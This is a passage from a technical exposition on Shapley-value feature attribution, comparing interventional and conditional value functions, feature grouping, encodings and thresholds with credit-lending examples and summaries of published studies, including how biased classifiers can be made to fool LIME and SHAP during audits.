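Sundararajan and Najmi also raise a practical difficulty. Conditional attribution needs reference records that share the applicant's values, but when features are continuous, nobody else may have exactly her income or her balance. In the raw data, any one known feature then identifies the applicant's own record, so whichever feature enters first gets the whole gap and, on average, all features get equal shares. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data made all ten attributions identical. The analyst can count nearby records as matches,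 but the attributions then depend on how close a match must be, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to decide that.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function. Because that function is hard to calculate, their software approximated it by assuming that the features are independent, which turns it into the interventional one. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional function is the right definition, and they wrote partly to stop others from "improving" SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately. Tree SHAP, the software's method for tree models, originally aimed to estimate the conditional version, but Janzing and colleagues note that its developers have since changed it. Two sets of SHAP values may therefore measure different things.

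### Records that no applicant could have

Interventional attribution has its own drawback, because it runs the model on records that could not exist. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a data set in which the third feature is the product of the other two. Suppose a lender records the size of a loan, its interest rate and the yearly interest. A loan of 10,000 at 5 per cent has yearly interest of 500. To leave out the yearly interest, the analyst replaces it with the figure from another borrower's file, so the model may have to score a loan of 10,000 at 5 per cent with yearly interest of 1,800. No such record appeared in the training data, so the score is an extrapolation that nobody has checked.

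According to Kumar and colleagues, Hooker and Mentch argued in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019) that shuffling correlated features forces the model to extrapolate into regions without data, and that the resulting importance numbers depend heavily on how it does so. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019), Aas, Jullum and Løland warned that assuming features are independent can produce very wrong explanations even for a linear model, and extended the usual SHAP estimator to dependent features.

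Both sides have run tests that could only confirm their own definition. Aas and colleagues report that their method comes closer to the true Shapley values, which they define as the conditional ones. Janzing and colleagues compared the two approaches on linear models, using simulated data and 1,000 small models built from smartphone sensor readings, and found the interventional version more accurate. They measured accuracy against the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is the interventional answer by definition. These experiments show how well each program calculates a given quantity, but not which quantity an explanation should contain.

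Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) make a more substantial argument in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. Real data often obey constraints, and one can use these to rewrite a model without changing its output on any real record. In an extreme version of the lender's data, the missed-payments column always equals the utilisation column. The applicant is still at 1 on both and the averages are still 0.

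| Model | Applicant's score | Interventional attribution | Conditional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1$ | 2 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| $2x_2$ | 2 | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| $50x_1 - 48x_2$ | 2 | 50 and −48 | 1 and 1 |

All four models give every real applicant the same score, so Frye and colleagues hold that they should get the same explanation. Conditional attribution gives them the same one because it evaluates the models only on records of real applicants. But the difference between the models matters to the engineer. If a clerk enters the utilisation wrongly by half a standard deviation, the score of the last model moves by 25, while the score of $x_1 + x_2$ moves by 0.5, and conditional attribution does not show this.

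Frye and colleagues showed how the argument bears on discrimination. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then adjusted it to penalise its use of the sex column. The adjusted model made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 per cent of the data. Averaged over the data, interventional attribution gave sex a value of zero in the adjusted model, while conditional attribution explained both models in much the same way. They concluded that the interventional method can hide a dependence on sex. The zero correctly describes how the network uses that column, but it is not evidence that the network treats men and women alike.

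A zero from conditional attribution doesn't prove equal treatment either. In an example by Mougan and colleagues, a model reads a feature that takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often. The protected feature, which the model doesn't read, is the square of that feature. Someone whose protected feature is 4 has a value of −2 or 2, and someone whose protected feature is 1 has a value of −1 or 1. Both pairs average to 0, so the conditional attribution for the protected feature is zero for everyone. The model's output still depends statistically on the protected feature, because everyone with a 4, and no one with a 1, gets one of the two extreme scores.

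In another of Frye and colleagues' experiments, the made-up records led to wrong explanations in a case where the right answer was known. Each record had twenty readings. In 99 per cent of the records, the readings were all close to 0 or all close to 1. In the rest, the outliers, the first five readings were close to the opposite value from the other fifteen. A standard outlier detector found every outlier, and a correct explanation should give its five largest numbers to the first five readings. Interventional attribution failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional attribution failed far less often. The interventional method failed because combining a record of zeros with a record of ones produces a mixture that the detector rightly treats as an outlier, so the method was comparing each outlier with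 other outliers it had created.

Conditional attribution also has a clear meaning when the model is very good. Frye and colleagues prove that, as a model approaches the true probabilities, its conditional value function approaches the probability of the outcome given the known features. The attribution then measures how well each feature predicts the outcome, whichever features the model uses. They checked this with a model that predicted from people's use of ten other drugs whether they had taken LSD. They trained a new model on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the conditional attributions of the original model.

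### Kumar and colleagues' case against both

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two value functions is a "catch-22". They accept the objection that the interventional function relies on impossible records. They also argue that the conditional function requires a lot of extra modelling, because an exact calculation with $d$ features needs $2^d$ different distributions, and that the result depends on which columns the analyst decides to explain.

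Suppose that a lender adds 6 points only when high utilisation and recent inquiries occur together, that the two are independent and that almost nobody in the reference group has either. For an applicant with both, knowing only one of these barely changes the expected score, so each gets an attribution of 3. Suppose the analyst then adds an identical inquiries column from another credit bureau. Knowing either inquiries column now reveals the other. Utilisation adds the 6 points whenever it doesn't enter first, which happens in two thirds of the orders, so its attribution rises to 4. The two inquiries columns get 1 each. Their total is 2 instead of 3, although the lender's rule and the applicant are the same. Interventional attribution would give the unused copy zero and leave the other two features at 3.

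The same dependence on the list of columns also explains another of Sundararajan and Najmi's complaints, that conditional attributions for a sum of two models don't equal the sum of the attributions for each. In their example, a feature gets 22.5 for one model and nothing for the other, but 13.25 for the two combined. They explained each separate model using only the feature it depends on, and the combined model using both. If both features are included every time, the first feature gets 11.25 for one model and 2 for the other, which add up to 13.25.

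Some researchers have proposed using causal knowledge to decide which of several correlated features should get the credit. Kumar and colleagues describe one such method, which uses only the orderings that add causes before their effects. They consider the method's sensitivity to the analyst's prior knowledge a significant limitation.

They also argue that independence would not fix the method. If a model multiplies several independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output. With values of 10 and 0.5, the product is 5 and each feature gets 2.5, although one value is twenty times the other. This is a fair warning to people who read attributions as a measure of size, but it is a weaker objection to the engineer's ledger, because the even split follows from symmetry, as it did for the lender's extra points.

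They conclude that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general solution for measuring feature importance, and contrast them with more focused approaches built for specific uses. Someone could accept all their examples and still use a Shapley value for a specific purpose, as long as the purpose determines the value function. Chen and colleagues took this position in the same year.

### True to the model or true to the data

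Chen and colleagues recommend interventional attribution for being true to the model and conditional attribution for being true to the data. They worked with linear models, where the interventional answer is simple, and derived a faster way to calculate the conditional one by assuming that the features are normally distributed. In a simulation with coefficients of 1, 2 and 3 and an input of 1 on each feature, both methods gave 1, 2 and 3 when the features were independent. When features were correlated, the conditional method divided credit between them. If the last two have a correlation of 0.8, for example, their conditional attributions are 2.4 and 2.6. The estimates also needed more samples to converge when the correlation was higher.

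Chen and colleagues' first study of real data used health records of 25,535 people in the United States. A linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, which they deliberately left out. Interventional attribution gave body mass index no importance, because the model did not use it. When they included it among the features to explain, conditional attribution gave it a share and reduced the shares of the other features, because it is correlated with them. They suggest that an auditor could use this to detect a model that relies on a sensitive feature indirectly, through correlated features, after its builders have excluded it. They acknowledge that an auditor can also find these correlated features in other ways, such as by checking the correlations directly. A correlation is also unlikely to be mistaken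 for a description of the model's formula.

In the second study, Chen and colleagues tested which attribution would be more useful to a loan applicant. They trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. For each borrower, they ranked the features by each kind of Shapley value, reset up to ten of them, one after another, to their averages in the data set, and recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

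The interventional method was almost certain to do best on this test. Because a logistic regression is linear in log-odds, resetting one feature to its average lowers the log-odds by exactly that feature's interventional attribution. Ranking by interventional attribution therefore resets features in order of how much they lower the log-odds, and no other ranking can give a larger total reduction at any step. The test does illustrate the harm of using the wrong list. In the earlier example, an applicant who saw 0.8 beside missed payments and corrected that column would find her score unchanged.

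The test also differs from a real refusal. The data set consists of loans that the site issued, and the outcome is a change in log-odds rather than a decision. Resetting one column while the rest stay fixed can produce the same impossible records that critics of the interventional method object to. When a borrower pays off her cards, for example, other entries in her credit file usually change too.

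In the third study, Chen and colleagues used measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated each patient's response to a drug as the summed activity of 40 randomly chosen genes plus random noise, so they knew which genes were causal. They then fitted a Lasso regression, a linear model that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their conditional and interventional attributions separately. Both rankings found more of the 40 genes than chance would, and the conditional ranking found more than the interventional one.

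The result follows from how a Lasso treats correlated features. It tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and it may drop the one that matters. Interventional attribution gives the dropped gene zero, while conditional attribution gives it some of the credit for the correlated gene that was kept. This makes the conditional ranking a better list of candidates for laboratory tests, but it is not a list of causes, because genes that have no effect also get credit if they are correlated with one that does.

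Chen and colleagues then got a similar improvement without conditional attribution. They replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a related regression that spreads weight over correlated features, and ranked the genes by interventional attribution. This found more of the causal genes than interventional attribution of the Lasso did. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds. For a scientist looking for causal genes, the choice of model can therefore matter as much as the choice of value function.

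The three studies support the claim that the right value function depends on the question, though less evenly than the paper's structure suggests. The loan test confirms an algebraic identity, and the gene study uses one data set and a simulated response that is a plain sum. Neither experiment is needed to show that the two value functions differ, because they average over different records.

*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) compares three reference distributions and argues that none is correct in general. It calls the version that Janzing and colleagues defend "marginal" and uses "interventional" for a causal version, based on what happens when someone changes a feature in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) also calls Janzing and colleagues' version "marginal". Because terms vary between papers, readers have to check each paper's formula before comparing results.

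*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) tries to combine the two approaches by multiplying the model's output by the data density, a measure of how common a record is, so that impossible records count for little. However, the attributions then add up to a difference between two density-weighted scores, rather than simply accounting for the model's score.

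### How a biased model can pass inspection

Impossible records are also a security problem. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) considers a company that wants to use a discriminatory model but has to let a regulator examine it with these tools. LIME and the common form of SHAP run the model on altered records, which often look so unlike real ones that software can tell them apart. Slack and colleagues therefore built a model that discriminates when a record looks real and applies a harmless rule when it looks altered. The explanation then describes the harmless rule, because that rule produced nearly all the outputs that the explanation method used.

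Slack and colleagues tried this on data about criminal defendants, violent crime in American communities and German loan applicants. The hidden rule used only race in the first two cases and only gender in the third. LIME ranked a harmless feature first for every test case in the first two data sets and for 91 per cent of the loan applicants. SHAP was harder to fool. The sensitive feature lost its top place in 84 to 100 per cent of cases when the harmless rule used one feature, but in only about 70 per cent when it used two. They attribute this to efficiency, because contributions that must add up to a fixed gap tend to spread over several features.

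The models built to fool SHAP agreed with the discriminatory rule on only 75 to 91 per cent of real cases, so the company would have had to give up some of the discrimination it was trying to hide. The attack failed when the model could not reliably tell altered records from real ones. A regulator would have found the discrimination without using the explanations by comparing outcomes for real people by race, because the hidden rule followed race exactly.

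Conditional attribution closes this loophole in principle because it averages only over realistic records. In practice the analyst has to estimate which records are realistic, often with a second model, and the protection is only as good as that estimate. It is safer for an inspector to treat an explanation built from altered records as evidence only of how the model behaves on those records, and to check separately whether it behaves the same way on real applicants.

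### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not settled the security problem or the choice of value function. *SHLIME* (2025) aimed to prevent attacks like those Slack and colleagues had described almost six years earlier. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) states that the conditional version has become standard in Shapley-based explanation and sets the marginal version aside. It tries to reduce the computation needed for estimation by using tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many tables so they can make predictions about a new one with little further training. Such progress weakens the old objection that the conditional version is too hard to calculate, but it does not help decide whether a feature the model doesn't use should get credit.

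Sarpong and Commey (2026) don't treat either version as the default. They argue that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That goes a little too far when somebody has stated the purpose. If an engineer wants to know whether a model reads a column, the conditional answer of 0.8 for missed payments is wrong for her purpose. Their practical recommendation, that studies name the value function and reference behind their attributions, is easier to accept. Without that information, someone who sees a number beside missed payments can't tell whether the lender's model uses missed payments at all.

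## Encoded, engineered and grouped features

Two analysts can use the same model, value function and reference and still report different attributions because they differ on what counts as one feature. In the examples so far, each column was a fact that an applicant would recognise, such as a short credit history. Real models seldom use such columns, because engineers first turn the facts into numbers that suit the model. This may spread one fact across several columns or combine several facts in one.

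| What the applicant knows | What the model may read |
|---|---|
| She rents her home | Separate columns for "owns", "rents" and "lives with parents", with a 1 in one of them and 0 in the others (*one-hot encoding*) |
| She is 37 | A bin, such as 35 to 44 |
| She owes 9,000 on cards with a limit of 10,000 | Balance, limit and their ratio, utilisation |
| She left the income box blank | An average income, plus a flag that marks the value as missing |
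| A dozen facts about her spending | A few principal components, each a weighted mixture of all twelve |
| Her record with other lenders | One credit score, which the lender buys from an agency |

### Splitting one fact over several columns

Suppose a lender's model adds up separate terms. For one applicant, low income adds 0.36 to the score and high credit card utilisation adds 0.24, so income ranks first in the list of attributions. An engineer then replaces the income column with three columns, for salary, take-home pay and bank deposits, and gives each a third of the original weight. If the three always agree, no applicant's score changes. But each income column now adds only 0.12, so utilisation ranks first, and a reader who looks only at the top entry will conclude that card use mattered most.

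Under interventional attribution, duplicates that the model ignores don't cause this problem, however many there are, as *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) points out. The problem arises when training spreads the weight over the duplicates. An Elastic Net does this and a Lasso usually doesn't, so the choice of training method alone could decide whether income ranks first.

The simpler test of removing a column to see what is lost also fails when columns are duplicated. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) measure how much each part of a credit record adds to the odds of default once the rest is known. In their example, a file has two indicators of the same late payment. Removing one loses nothing because the other remains, so each gets zero even though the late payment is informative. Averaging over both orders in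 which the indicators can be added gives each one half of the late payment's contribution.

### Adding columns up or treating them as a block

Adding the three 0.12s and reporting 0.36 works in the income example because the model is a plain sum, but adding attributions can fail when the fact they represent interacts with another one.

Suppose the score is $a_1 \times a_2 \times b$, where $a_1$ is 1 if the card balance is above 5,000, $a_2$ is 1 if utilisation is above one half, $b$ is 1 if a payment was missed, and each is 0 otherwise. All three features are 0 for the reference, which scores 0, and 1 for the applicant, who scores 1. The score stays at 0 until the last feature enters, so that feature gets the full credit of 1. Each feature is last in a third of the orders and gets 1/3, so the two card features together get 2/3. If the analyst instead treats $a_1$ and $a_2$ as a *block*, meaning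 that they enter together, the block and the missed payment are each last in half of the orders, and the block gets 1/2.

The gap widens as the number of card columns grows. If $k$ columns describe the cards and the model multiplies them all by $b$, the card columns' attributions add up to $k/(k+1)$, while the block still gets 1/2. With nine card columns, the missed payment gets 0.1 when each column is attributed separately and 0.5 when the card columns are grouped. Splitting a fact into more columns can therefore make each column look less important while making their total look more important.

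Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, give the general formula. Divide the features into $m$ blocks $B_1, \dots, B_m$ so that each feature belongs to exactly one, and write $K$ for the set of block numbers. The value of block $k$ is

$$\phi_{B_k} = \sum_{T \subseteq K \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|T|!\,(m-|T|-1)!}{m!}\left[v(B_T \cup B_k) - v(B_T)\right]$$

where $B_T$ contains all the features in the blocks numbered in $T$. This is the ordinary Shapley formula with blocks as the players. It uses the same value function but evaluates it only for whole blocks, which saves a great deal of computation. Jullum and colleagues calculate that sorting 50 features into five blocks cuts the cost by a factor of more than ten trillion.

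*Why Groups Matter* (2024) restates the dummy and symmetry axioms for blocks of features. Symmetry then holds between blocks, so whoever chooses the blocks also decides which units count as equals.

An analyst who wants to keep the block's total but also see a number for each column can use the *Owen value*. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes it as the same average as the Shapley value, restricted to orders in which the members of each block follow one another. For a feature $i$ in block $k$, which has $n_k$ features, the formula is

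$$\psi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq K \setminus \{k\}}\;\sum_{S \subseteq B_k \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(m-|T|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|S|!\,(n_k-|S|-1)!}{n_k!}\left[v(B_T \cup S \cup \{i\}) - v(B_T \cup S)\right]$$

The fraction with $m$ averages over the orders of the blocks, and the one with $n_k$ averages over the orders inside the block. In the product example, four orders keep the card columns together. The missed payment comes last in two of them, and each card column comes last in one.

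| Method | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $b$ | Cards in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each column | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Shapley value of each block | | | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Owen value | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Owen values of a block's columns add up to the value of the block. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) notes that the Owen value is the Shapley value when every block contains just one feature.

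Jullum and colleagues prove that adding up the attributions of individual columns gives the same answer as treating the columns as a block, provided that two conditions hold. The model must be a sum of separate functions, one for each block, and the blocks must be statistically independent. They need independence because they use the conditional value function. Under interventional attribution, the first condition is enough.

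These conditions guarantee agreement, but the two answers can also agree without them. If a model multiplies one feature from each of two independent blocks, each block gets half of the interaction either way. In simulations with ten features, Jullum and colleagues found that adding such products to a linear model did not make the two answers differ, but correlation between the blocks did. They also report a large difference for curved interactions between pairs of independent features. By definition, both methods divide any function of two independent features identically, so this difference may come from how they estimated the values.

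### Categories

Analysts most often add up columns when the columns are one-hot. Suppose a model adds 2 points for renting and subtracts 1 for owning. Compared with a reference who owns, an applicant who rents gets 2 points for "rents" and 1 for "does not own", so one fact appears twice in the list. If an engineer drops the "owns" column, lowers the starting score by 1 and makes the model add 3 points for renting and 1 for living with parents, every possible applicant keeps the same score, but "rents" now gets 3 points. A contribution of 2.5 from utilisation would therefore rank above "rents" under the first coding but below it under the second.

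In this model, the columns' attributions at least add up to 3 under both codings. With interactions, even the totals can differ. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that replacing one-hot columns independently can also produce records with several categories active at once. For example, combining an applicant's "rents" column with the reference's "owns" column describes someone who both rents and owns the same home.

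Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, prove that when a category's encoded columns are treated as a block, the block has the same Shapley value the original category would have had if it had been a direct input to the model, whatever the encoding. Summing the columns' separate Shapley values does not guarantee this. In a small model with three continuous features and one category, they found that the sign of the category's summed value changed with the encoding and often differed from the sign without any encoding.

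They also trained a random forest, an average of many decision trees, on census data with four features: marital status, type of employer, race and education. For 10 per cent of 5,000 people, adding up the attributions of each feature's columns ranked the features differently from treating the columns as a block. Education looked important when its columns were summed but unimportant when they were treated as a block. They warn that the 10 per cent could be higher or lower on other data, and a model with only four inputs, all of them categories, is unusual. Still, adding up columns is widespread, and *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls it "a common misconception" that this recovers the category's own value.

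*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* treats the encoding and the model as one function. The explainer changes "rents" to "owns" in the original record, the software encodes the result, and the model scores it. This avoids impossible categories and gives housing a single entry in the list of attributions.

### Bins and merged categories

Amoukou and colleagues prove that a smooth, reversible change to a feature, such as changing its units or replacing income with its logarithm, leaves Shapley values the same as long as the model is adjusted to match. Binning is different because it can't be reversed. A model given only "35 to 44" must treat 35 and 44 the same.

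*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) tests how much the representation of features matters. It uses two sets of 2018 American Community Survey records for Virginia. The first has 46,144 people and eight features, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The second has 25,524 people and sixteen features, and the task is to predict whether someone has public health insurance. The model is a large set of decision trees.

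In one person's income prediction, age was the most important feature, with a value of 0.99. Hwang and colleagues then divided age into twelve bins of equal width and replaced each person's age with the median of their bin. Age fell to fifth place, with a value of 0.37, although the model had not changed.

They also ran wider tests in which they retrained the model on the binned ages. Age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking for some people, and it often fell by three to five places when it had been the most important feature. The income data have only eight original features, so a move of 20 places is possible only because the ranking lists each one-hot column separately.

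The retrained models do not show that SHAP was wrong, because a model that sees only two age groups has less information about age, and a smaller attribution may correctly describe what it does. In their other experiments, Hwang and colleagues tested the explanations more directly by keeping the model fixed and changing only the explainer's input. A search program tried 300 sets of bin boundaries between the ages of 17 and 94 to find those that pushed age furthest down the ranking.

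The search had one constraint, which was that *fidelity* had to be at least as high as with equal-width bins. The paper defines fidelity as the share of people for whom the contributions still add up to the class that the model originally predicted. On the income data, fidelity was 88.6 per cent with two bins and 94.6 per cent with seven. On the insurance data, it ranged from 94.4 to 97.4 per cent. Merging racial categories reduced fidelity even less, leaving it at 98 per cent or above. When Hwang and colleagues merged White and Black people into one category on the insurance data, the importance of race fell almost to zero. They measured the importance of race by summing over its one-hot columns, so their figures for race are not block values.

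A fidelity of 88.6 per cent means that about one explanation in nine pointed to the wrong class. Even when the class was right, the explained score was for someone with a rounded age. An auditor who has the score the lender used can therefore check whether the contributions add up to it. Hwang and colleagues assume an auditor with less access, who receives only the prepared data and can run the model but cannot see how the vendor built the columns.

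*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) repeated the fixed-model test with a random forest and a different census data set. Binning age changed the predicted class for only 0.8 to 5.8 per cent of people and barely changed the model's overall accuracy, but a large majority of people received a materially different SHAP attribution. In some conditions, LIME attributions for the same people changed no more than they do between two runs on identical data. Checking that an altered input leads to the same decision therefore doesn't establish that the explanation is the same.

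### Ratios and bought scores

Card utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so any two of the three determine the other. Suppose a model's score is 10 times utilisation. The applicant owes 9,000 on a limit of 10,000 and scores 9. The reference owes 2,000 on a limit of 20,000 and scores 1. There are at least three correct ways to attribute the 8-point gap.

| What counts as a feature | Attribution |
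|---|---|
| Balance, limit and utilisation as separate columns | Utilisation 8, balance 0, limit 0 |
| Balance and limit, with utilisation recalculated each time | Balance 5.25, limit 2.75 |
| All three as one block | Card credit 8 |

The first row shows which column the model uses. The second is more helpful to someone deciding whether to pay down their cards or ask for a higher limit. To calculate the second row, the analyst recomputes the ratio for every combination of balance and limit. For example, with the applicant's balance and the reference's limit, utilisation is 45 per cent and the score is 4.5.

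The separate columns also produce impossible records, like the loan whose yearly interest didn't match its rate. The applicant's and the reference's fields can be combined in eight ways, but only the two original records are consistent. This model uses only the utilisation column, so the mismatch doesn't affect its attributions, but it could distort those of a model that uses all three.

Sudjianto and Burakov group the features in their simulated credit file into six blocks and replace each block as a whole. The blocks are card credit, late payments, age of the file, recent credit seeking, instalment loans and public records. The late-payment block includes counts of accounts at least 30, 60 and 90 days overdue. Replacing those counts separately could produce an impossible file, with more accounts at least 60 days overdue than at least 30. With six blocks, calculating the attributions exactly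 takes only 64 model runs per reference record. The blocks can still form implausible combinations, and Sudjianto and Burakov say they don't check for this.

However, a block loses detail. As they point out, a positive value for card credit doesn't show whether the trouble was high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit, which matters when a lender has to give a reason. They also warn that the single-column TreeSHAP values that software reports don't generally add up to the block's value. The Owen value would give each field a number, but its calculation lets the block's fields enter one at a time, which brings back the impossible records. Recalculating the ratio avoids both problems whenever the analyst knows the formula.

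The inputs behind a score that the lender buys from an agency are even harder to see. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) simulates a bank whose model uses fraud and credit scores from outside companies along with the bank's own data. An explanation of the bank's model alone shows that the two scores matter, which tells an applicant very little. The paper proposes that the bank send each company the amount attributed to its score. The company then divides that amount among its own inputs and returns the result.

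Suppose, in the product example, that an agency supplies $a_1 \times a_2$ as a single score and the bank multiplies it by $b$. The bank attributes 1/2 to the score, and the agency splits that equally, giving 1/4 to each of its two inputs. These are the Owen values. Someone with access to both models who explained every column separately would get 1/3 for each instead. The method also requires the agency's cooperation. In the simulation, each input belongs to only one of the three models, but a real bank might hold its own record of a late payment that also lowers the agency's score. The late payment would then appear twice on the list.

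### Features that people can interpret

A correct attribution helps little if the reader doesn't understand the feature. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes work with social workers who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. They used a risk score from 1 to 20, produced by a linear model with more than 400 features. When Zytek and colleagues added explanations of each score, most of the confusion and distrust came from the features, and much less came from the type of model or explanation.

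Some of the confusion came from wording. The explanations included entries such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE", where the social workers preferred "the child has no siblings". They also found "gender: male" easier to read than "gender is male: TRUE". Other entries were readable but made no sense as reasons. When an explanation showed that two parents' missing dates of birth greatly reduced the risk, one expert objected, "I can't imagine [that] is protective." The attribution may have been right about the model, but the expert was judging it as a claim about children, and a missing date may reflect an office's record-keeping more than a child's circumstances.

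Zytek and colleagues distinguish several properties that people tend to group under "interpretable". A *readable* feature uses words its audience knows, unlike a label such as "x12" or an unexplained principal component. An *understandable* feature refers to something people can reason about, which usually excludes the logarithm of humidity. A *meaningful* feature is one that users have reason to think is related to the outcome. A *trackable* feature can be traced to the raw data, so values filled in by software should be marked. A *simulatable* feature is one that people can recalculate by hand. "Test grade over time" is not simulatable because it could mean a trend or the difference between two grades.

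Engineers who are debugging a model need the columns as the model reads them, while social workers need facts about a family. Zytek and colleagues therefore recommend reversing the usual transformations, such as by turning one-hot columns back into a category. They prefer meaningful bins, such as infant, toddler and teenager, to bins of equal width. They also suggest combining counts of physical, sexual and emotional abuse referrals into one total.

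These recommendations come from the team's own projects, and little other evidence exists to test them. In a review of 106 papers that mention interpretable features, Zytek and colleagues found only 30 with any definition or measure and just one that measured interpretability directly in a user study. Their advice on combining columns also has a problem that follows from the arithmetic above. If an analyst merges three referral counts on the screen and adds up their attributions, the total may differ from the value of the three counts as a block.

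### Who chooses the blocks

Jullum and colleagues say there is no gold standard for grouping features, and it may help to compute several groupings of the same case. They suggest grouping by meaning or by correlation. *Shapley Sets* (2023) uses an algorithm to look for groups of features that do not interact with one another in the model. This keeps the lender from choosing convenient groups, but the algorithm's groups may not mean anything to an applicant.

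An example from Jullum and colleagues shows how a sensible grouping can hide a sensitive attribute. They group the 23 features of a car insurance claims model into three blocks: personal information, track record and the car. For a 37-year-old driver with a revoked licence and ten penalty points, the track record block substantially raises the predicted probability of a claim, which is easy to understand. But the personal block combines gender, marital status and single parenthood with income and distance to work. If gender added 0.05 to the probability and a short commute subtracted 0.05, the block's attribution could be zero. Grouping by correlation can have a similar effect, since it may put race in the same block as neighbourhood.

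Listing encoded columns separately can also hide an attribute. If a lender spreads race over eight one-hot columns and lists only the largest few contributions, race may never appear, even though its columns together matter a good deal. Grouping all the race columns, and only those, into one block would reveal this. Under interventional attribution, that block would not reveal a model's reliance on neighbourhood as a proxy for race.

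An auditor can limit these risks by fixing the blocks before seeing any results and keeping each protected attribute in its own block. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits also cover how the vendor prepared the data. An auditor who receives only binned ages, for example, can't try other bin boundaries.

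## From risk score to refusal: the threshold

The lender writes to the applicant to refuse the loan. The letter doesn't mention the applicant's 6 points, and someone who scored 4 would have received the same letter. Even if the lender only compares the score with a threshold, explaining why the applicant scored 6 doesn't explain the refusal.

To keep the two apart, write the decision as a function of its own:

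$$D(x) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f(x) \ge t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $t$ is the threshold and 1 means a refusal. Some papers draw this line with care. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) uses "output" for $f(x)$ and "outcome" for the thresholded value, and *P²CE* (2026) states the threshold separately from the model's estimated probability. Others cross the line without comment. Sundararajan and Najmi define attribution as distributing a prediction score over the features, and then write that attributions for a loan model show "how influential a feature was to the loan decision".

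### Shapley values of the refusal

The Shapley formula can be applied to the decision $D$ as well as to the score. A set of marks is then worth 1 if the lender would refuse someone with only those marks, and 0 otherwise. Points still add up as the features enter, but the feature that brings the total up to the threshold gets all the credit. If the threshold is 4, the order utilisation, history, inquiries gives totals of 3, 5 and 6, so history gets the credit. The order utilisation, inquiries, history gives totals of 3, 4 and 6, so inquiries get it. In the other four orders, utilisation brings the total to 4 or more. Its Shapley value for the refusal is therefore 2/3, and history and inquiries get 1/6 each.

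| Threshold | Shapley values of the score (utilisation, history, inquiries) | Shapley values of the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3, 2, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 5 | 3, 2, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 1 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The lender can move the threshold without changing the model, which alters the right-hand column but not the middle one. At a threshold of 6, the lender refuses only people with all three marks, so the 1-point mark matters as much as the 3-point mark. At 5, it refuses everyone with both the utilisation and history marks and nobody else, so recent inquiries make no difference. If an applicant divided the blame in proportion to her points, the shares would be one half, one third and one sixth, which is not the right division at any of the six thresholds.

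The additivity axiom connects the two columns. The score is the number of thresholds from 1 to 6 that a person reaches, and this applicant, with a score of 6, reaches them all. The score is therefore the sum of six refusal functions, and its attributions are the sums of theirs. Adding up the right-hand column gives 3 for utilisation, 2 for history and 1 for inquiries. The score attribution thus accounts for every threshold the lender might have used, while the applicant faced only one of them.

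When the reference is a group, a feature can have an attribution of zero for the score but not for the decision. Suppose a score is the sum of two independent, normally distributed features with equal spread, and the lender refuses anyone more than one standard deviation above the average score. It accepts 84 per cent of people. Someone who is exactly average on both features has an average score, so both features get zero for the score. But this person is certain to be accepted, and the features split the difference between 1 and the group's 0.84 equally, so each gets 0.08 for the decision. Learning that a feature is average rules out the extreme values that lead to refusal. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) describes this effect, and also finds cases in which a feature's attribution is positive for the probability and negative for the decision.

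### Features as voters

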